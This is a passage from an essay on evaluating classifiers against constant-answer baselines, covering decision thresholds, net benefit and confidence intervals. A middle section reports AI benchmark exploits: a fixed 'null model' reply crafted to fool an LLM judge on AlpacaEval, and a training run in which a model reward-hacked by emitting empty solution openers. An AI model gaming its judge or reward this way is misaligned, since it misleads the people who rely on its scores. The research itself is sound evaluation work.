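This is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and three at t = 0.75. The rule resembles a detector's decision threshold, but the designers state the penalty for a mistake in advance.

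OpenAI's post about the paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the post's figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
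| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini ranks first, although three-quarters of its answers are wrong. With a one-point penalty, it ranks far below GPT-5-thinking-mini, and a system that always abstains outscores both. Under that penalty, a model outscores constant abstention only if more than half of its attempted answers are correct. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of its attempts, and Finley's tornado forecasts also failed to meet this condition.

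The result doesn't make the penalty a bad idea. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, GPT-5-thinking-mini's answers did slightly more harm than good on these questions, and o4-mini's did about three times as much harm as good. But neither model was told about the penalty, and a model that was told could abstain more often. OpenAI also chose the questions to be hard for earlier models, and on an easier set both models would probably beat constant abstention.

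Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements would have little effect while most leaderboards still reward guessing.

### Graders that a fixed reply can sway

When a question has no single correct answer, researchers often use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model responds to 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a reference answer. The win rate measures how often the judge prefers the model's response. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

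In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. They arranged the reply's text so that the judge model would confuse the instructions in its prompt with the answers. This alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. They then used an automated search to find a prefix that made the judge favour the reply more strongly, which raised the rate to 86.5%. The best model with a verified result at the time had 57.5%.

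The researchers assumed that someone trying to cheat would not have the test instructions, so they searched for a constant reply using instructions from other public datasets. The reply still worked on AlpacaEval, and similar methods got high scores on two other benchmarks that use models as judges. Rewording the judge's prompt and filtering out statistically unusual text did not reliably stop this kind of cheating.

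Later work found that a judge can fail without such careful preparation. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution and supply the reward for training another model. In one training run, the model stopped solving problems and produced only short phrases of the kind that usually introduce a solution, because the judge kept accepting them. This attack emerged from training without anyone designing it, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Tuning a threshold for accuracy can produce the always-negative rule in a similar way.

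Some large general-purpose models accepted empty opening phrases as correct answers more than half the time on some tests. The researchers then trained a new judge with about 20,000 extra examples of such openings, all labeled as wrong, and its rate of false acceptances fell almost to zero. This training protects against replies like those, but a different fixed reply might still be accepted.

Judges can also be inconsistent when nobody is trying to fool them. MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, uses one model to judge all its tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave this judge the same input twice and got different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks. The judge also rejected correct paraphrases of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

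A grader is a classifier, so it can drift towards a constant verdict too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use *Veritas* to generate grading programs automatically. On Terminal-Bench, its graders correctly failed the do-nothing agent on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A grader that failed every attempt would have scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The researchers compare graders by Cohen's kappa, which is zero for any grader that always gives the same verdict.

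### Which cases resemble the rare-class problem

These failures have different causes, so changing the mix of cases would fix only some of them.

| Constant system | Does its score depend on the mix of cases? | Did someone have to optimize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing on τ-bench | Yes, it equals the share of tasks that need no change or text | No |
| Submit nothing on WildClawBench | No, the scorer ignored its own validity check | No |
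| Submit no records on ComtradeBench | No, the scorer rewarded a tidy report | Only to the extent of writing the report |
| Always refuse or always abstain | Only if the evaluator pools both kinds of case | No |
| Always guess | Yes, it depends on how many guesses are right | No, though training can encourage it |
| Null model on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Hardly, since it ignores every instruction | Yes, deliberately |
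| Empty opening phrases | Hardly, since the judge accepts them for many questions | Yes, but training did it unintentionally |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench is the closest match to the constant tornado forecast, because its score comes directly from the class mix. But the tasks it passes are a minority, and it beat the GPT-4o agent because that agent was weak, whereas the constant forecast beat Finley because tornadoes were rare. Always refusing and always abstaining do well on one-sided scores, however common harmful requests or difficult questions are.

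The null model is only an analogy to the constant classifier. Both always give the same output, but the null model won by misleading the judge about what it was reading, so a balanced set of instructions would have made no difference. The WildClawBench case is an ordinary programming error, which an evaluator could have found before the benchmark's release by submitting an empty file. The same check would have missed the null model, because its reply took deliberate work to find.

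## Choosing and reporting metrics that a constant answer cannot pass

Many of these failures begin when someone picks a metric before deciding what the score is for. An evaluator can avoid most of them by first identifying the decision the detector will inform and choosing the metric last.

### The decision and the class mix

The evaluator should first write down what people will do when the detector flags a case, and whom each kind of error harms. In the screening example, suppose a flag sends a patient for a follow-up examination. An ill patient whom the detector misses gets a late diagnosis, while a healthy patient whom it flags has an unnecessary examination that the clinic pays for.

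Anyone who skips this step still makes the judgment by choosing a metric. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy fits a decision only if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. They used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

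A report should also state the prevalence in the test set and the prevalence expected in use. Readers need the first to work out what a constant answer would score on the test, and the second to recalculate precision at that prevalence. If the prevalence in use is unknown, the report can give a range. The screening model's precision would be 0.02 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 0.25 at 2%.

### Baselines and full counts

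Before scoring the detector, the evaluator should run three simple rules through the scoring program: one that always answers negative, one that always answers positive, and one that flags as many cases as the detector but picks them at random. The formulas already give the scores these rules should get, so running them tests the program, which may fill in undefined values, treat the wrong class as positive or give credit for an empty submission.

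The random rule shows whether the model's flags are better than chance, which a comparison with a constant answer can hide. Flagging 575 screening cases at random, the same number the model flags, would give about 6 hits and an accuracy of 0.934, below the model's 0.949. The random rule needs many runs because it might get two hits in one run and ten in the next.

*Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions* (Briggs and Ruppert, 2004) describes two alternative-medicine practitioners who tried to tell which of 36 patients had a disease. One answered "no disease" for every patient. The other was less accurate than that constant answer, and a statistical test found no clear link between that practitioner's diagnoses and the truth.

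The evaluator should then publish all four counts of the confusion matrix, with the TPR and TNR. Readers can use the counts to calculate any other metric for that threshold and weigh the harms themselves. Weigel, Detman and colleagues (2006) recommend this for solar storm warnings in *Decision theory and the analysis of rare event space weather forecasts*. Model builders rarely know what a false alarm costs a power company, and the company may not want its competitors to find out. If the builders publish hits and false alarms for storms of several sizes, each company can privately apply its own costs.

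### Choosing a summary

A single number is still useful for comparing detectors. The best metric depends on whether people can act on each case separately. Flores and colleagues give intensive-care beds as an example where they can't, because giving a bed to one patient takes it from another.

The table shows three ways to set a threshold for the "excellent" bell-curve classifier described earlier, on 10,000 cases with 100 positives.

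| How the evaluator sets the threshold | Positives found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 1% | 75 | 99 | 0.43 |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 46 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Budget of 100 reviews | 63 | 37 | 0.63 |
| Budget of 200 reviews | 77 | 123 | 0.39 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss does 19 times the harm of a false alarm | 83 | 200 | 0.29 |

**TPR at a fixed false positive rate** doesn't depend on prevalence, so it suits comparisons between test sets. A constant answer can't do well on it. If the false positive rate is limited to 1%, flagging everything exceeds the limit, flagging nothing finds no positives, and flagging 1% of cases at random finds only about 1% of the positives. But someone has to choose the limit, and a rate that sounds low can still produce too many alarms. On a million payments a day, 1% is nearly 10,000 false alarms. Measuring TPR at a very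 low limit also requires many negatives.

**Precision within a review budget** suits a team that can check a fixed number of cases. Random flagging gets a precision equal to the prevalence. When the budget and the number of positives are fixed, precision and recall rank detectors in the same order. If there are fewer positives than reviews, even a perfect detector scores below 1. With 200 reviews and 100 positives, it gets 0.5. Using this measure also means assuming that every review in the budget is worth doing, which may not be true on a day with few positives.

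**Expected cost** is the best choice when people can decide each case separately and say roughly how the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm. With the harms in the bottom row, the detector's 17 misses and 200 false alarms do as much harm as 523 false alarms. Never acting would be equivalent to 1,900 false alarms, and always acting to 9,900.

An experiment by Baygin and colleagues shows how much worse a detector can perform when its threshold was chosen for another metric. They chose thresholds for one detector on 2,000 cases, then tested them on another 2,000. The prevalence was 10%, and they counted each miss as 20 false alarms. The two constant rules in the table are added for comparison.

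| Rule for choosing the threshold | TPR | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.78 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Default of 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest Peirce score | 0.89 | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.92 | 0.591 | 279.5 |
| TPR of at least 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.515 | 274.0 |
| Always positive | 1 | 0.182 | 900.0 |
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 2,000.0 |

The threshold with the highest F1 cost the most of the five, though still far less than either constant rule. A detector tuned to the wrong metric can therefore be useful and still do much more harm than necessary.

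### Net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) developed a form of expected cost that requires the user to judge only the threshold probability t at which acting on a case becomes worthwhile.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive t from the gain P from acting on a positive case and the loss L from acting on a negative one. Acting breaks even when tP equals (1 − t)L, so t / (1 − t) = L / P. Someone with a t of 5% therefore thinks that 19 false alarms cancel out one hit. Subtracting the false alarms at this rate gives:

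net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 positives in every 100 cases with no false alarms. Since true positives equal all positives minus the misses, the detector with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost.

The idea goes back to the dispute over Finley. In the 1884 paper that introduced his score, Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, writes the formula as (p × TP − l × FP) / N, where p is the profit from a hit, l the loss from a false alarm and N the number of cases. Dividing this by p gives net benefit.

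### Acting on everyone and on no one

A detector is worth using only if it beats both constant policies. The net benefit is 0 for acting on no one and π − (1 − π) × t / (1 − t) for acting on everyone. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 cases for the screening model and for the stricter model with 76 hits and 99 false alarms.

| t | False alarms that cancel one hit | Act on no one | Act on everyone | Screening model | Stricter model |
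|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0 | −421 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | −1,000 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −2,375 | −43.8 | 51.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −9,800 | −415 | −23 |

The screening model beats both constant policies only when t is between about 0.2% and 13.9%. To find the upper limit, compare the model with acting on no one. The two policies differ only on the flagged cases, where the model gains TP hits and FP false alarms. That is worthwhile if TP is greater than FP × t / (1 − t), which rearranges to:

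t < TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 575 = 13.9%

The upper limit is therefore the model's precision. Briggs and Ruppert derive the same condition for cases where never acting is better than always acting.

For the lower limit, compare the model with acting on everyone. These policies differ only on the unflagged cases, where acting on everyone gains FN hits and TN false alarms. The model is better if FN is less than TN × t / (1 − t), or:

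t > FN / (FN + TN) = 20 / 9,425 = 0.21%

This is the share of unflagged cases that are positive. A detector therefore helps anyone whose t lies between the risk in an unflagged case and the risk in a flagged one. For Finley's forecasts, these risks are the two tornado rates that Köppen compared, 0.9% and 28%, and the difference between them is Clayton's score.

Accuracy and Peirce's score each correspond to one row of the table. When t is 50%, net benefit is (TP − FP) / n, which is the detector's accuracy minus the accuracy of always answering negative. When t equals the prevalence, here 1%, net benefit is the prevalence times Peirce's score. The two models have equal Peirce scores, so they tie in that row. The stricter model is better for anyone with a higher t.

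The useful range also moves as positives get rarer. With the same TPR and TNR at a prevalence of 0.1%, the screening model would help only if t were between 0.02% and 1.6%. Stephenson (2025) identifies a consequence for extreme weather in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. Precision must exceed t, so the number of warnings per event must be less than TPR / t. If t stays fixed and TPR falls towards zero, as it usually does for extreme events, a useful system must issue far fewer warnings than there are events.

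Acting on everyone is sometimes hard to beat. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of 100 men with a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 men, including 22 of the 25. If a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, t is 10%, and the marker's net benefit is 22% − 50% / 9, or 16.4%. Biopsying all the men gives 25% − 75% / 9, or 16.7%. The marker finds 88% of the cancers and spares 28 men a biopsy, but at this t it is slightly worse than biopsying everyone. The formula for the lower limit gives 3/28, so the marker helps only doctors with a t above about 11%.

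Probabilities that are too low can also make a detector worse than a constant policy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) cites a prostate model that had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

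Some medical AI studies now make these comparisons. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* evaluates screening for opioid misuse and credits a classifier with clinical value only where it beats both constant policies. *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status* reports a model that generally did better than treating everyone but, at several values of t, only slightly better than treating no one. The paper concludes that the results do not establish clinical utility.

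### When people disagree about the harms

Vickers and colleagues answer the objection that t is subjective by saying that evaluators of net benefit need only a range of reasonable values for it. In their example, a urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, but can imagine some colleagues doing a biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. Nobody should go below 5%, because a biopsy carries about a 4% risk of infection. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. The range is therefore 5% to 20%.

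Evaluators can then plot net benefit against t (the "decision curve") and look for a detector that is best across the whole range. If one exists, nobody has to settle the disagreement. In the screening example, the stricter model beats the other three policies at every t from 5% to 20%. If the reasonable range were 0.5% to 5%, the better model would change at 1%, and people would have to discuss the harms more closely.

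The 2019 guide says that if nobody can suggest even a range for t, the model is useless for decisions, because no one would know whether a predicted risk of 40% was high or low. That is right for a single clinic, but a developer may have many users with different values of t.

For such cases, Flores and colleagues average the expected cost over a range. Their example is tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, for which experts have proposed risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. They compared four prediction models, one of which they had adjusted for decisions near 2%. The adjusted model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, because that score averages over every t from 0 to 1. But it had the lowest average cost over the range from 1.66% to 3%, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. They report that moderate changes to the range did not alter this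 ranking.

A low average cost may also be the wrong goal. Stephenson considers a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. Average losses are lowest with a false positive rate of 8%, at which the forecasts catch just under half of the events. A user who mainly fears an unusually bad month should accept a false positive rate of 23%, at which the forecasts catch about three-quarters of the events. Net benefit is a better metric for a large hospital or insurer, which can absorb a bad month, than for a farmer who could be ruined by one.

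### Tuning to net benefit

Goodhart's law applies to net benefit too. A constant answer can't score above the better of the two constant policies, but developers can still choose a threshold t that favors their detector after seeing the results, or test many detectors and report only the luckiest. If 100 detectors each have a true TPR of 0.7 and their errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will find every positive in a test set with ten.

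Evaluators can limit this by fixing the range of t before anyone sees a score. The 2019 guide warns researchers against noticing that a model does well between 30% and 40% and then recommending action at those risks. Evaluators can also keep some test cases hidden until the developers have chosen a detector and a threshold. Of the five thresholds in Baygin and colleagues' experiment, the one with the lowest cost on the first set of cases no longer had the lowest cost on the second. Hidden cases lose their value if developers submit repeatedly and keep whatever scores best.

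Finally, they can use one metric to select a detector and others to report on it. A team might select by net benefit, then publish the TPR, TNR and precision on the hidden cases. A detector that gained its score through a quirk of one metric is likely to look odd on another, though this won't stop someone determined to cheat.

### Uncertainty when positives are few

Suppose a detector catches 9 of the 10 positives in a test. Its measured TPR is 0.9, but ten cases say little about the next thousand. The usual textbook interval, 0.9 ± 0.19, goes above 1, which is impossible. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1. For a measured rate p on n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

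[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a detector finds 9 out of 10 positives, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is (0.9 + 0.192 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or 0.60 to 0.98. The detector might therefore miss anywhere from one positive in 50 to two in five. Even finding all 10 gives an interval from 0.72 to 1.

| Positives found | 95% interval for TPR | Random cases needed at 1% prevalence |
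|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 to 0.98 | about 1,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | about 10,000 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | about 100,000 |

At 1% prevalence, a test of 1,000 cases has only about ten positives from which to estimate the TPR. The resulting uncertainty affects the lower limit on t much more than the upper limit. If the false positive rate is 5% and the true TPR is anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98, the upper limit is between 11% and 17%, while the lower limit is between 0.02% and 0.43%. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether someone with a t of 0.1% should use the detector or act on everyone.

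The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test with 700 recordings from just ten people and an accuracy of 0.857. Treating the recordings as independent gave an interval of 0.83 to 0.88. Allowing for repeated recordings of the same people gave 0.68 to 0.92.

Comparisons between detectors are just as unreliable. If one finds nine of ten positives and another finds seven of the same ten, they may disagree on only two cases. Two equally good detectors that disagreed on two cases would have both go in favor of the same detector half of the time, so this is hardly evidence that the first is better. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should still take the option with the higher expected benefit, just as a commuter would take the bus route that had been faster on average. That is sensible advice for making a choice,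 but a published score also needs an interval so that readers can judge whether it is likely to be similar on new data.

### A checklist for reading someone else's score

1. Which class is positive, and how many positives and negatives did the test contain?
2. What would "always yes" and "always no" have scored on the same test?
3. Does the report give all four counts, or enough to work them out?
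4. What would the precision be at the prevalence where you plan to use the detector?
5. How did the developers choose the threshold, and did they use the test cases to do it?
6. How wide is the interval for TPR, given the number of independent positives?
7. At what probability would you act, and is it between the risk in an unflagged case and the risk in a flagged one?
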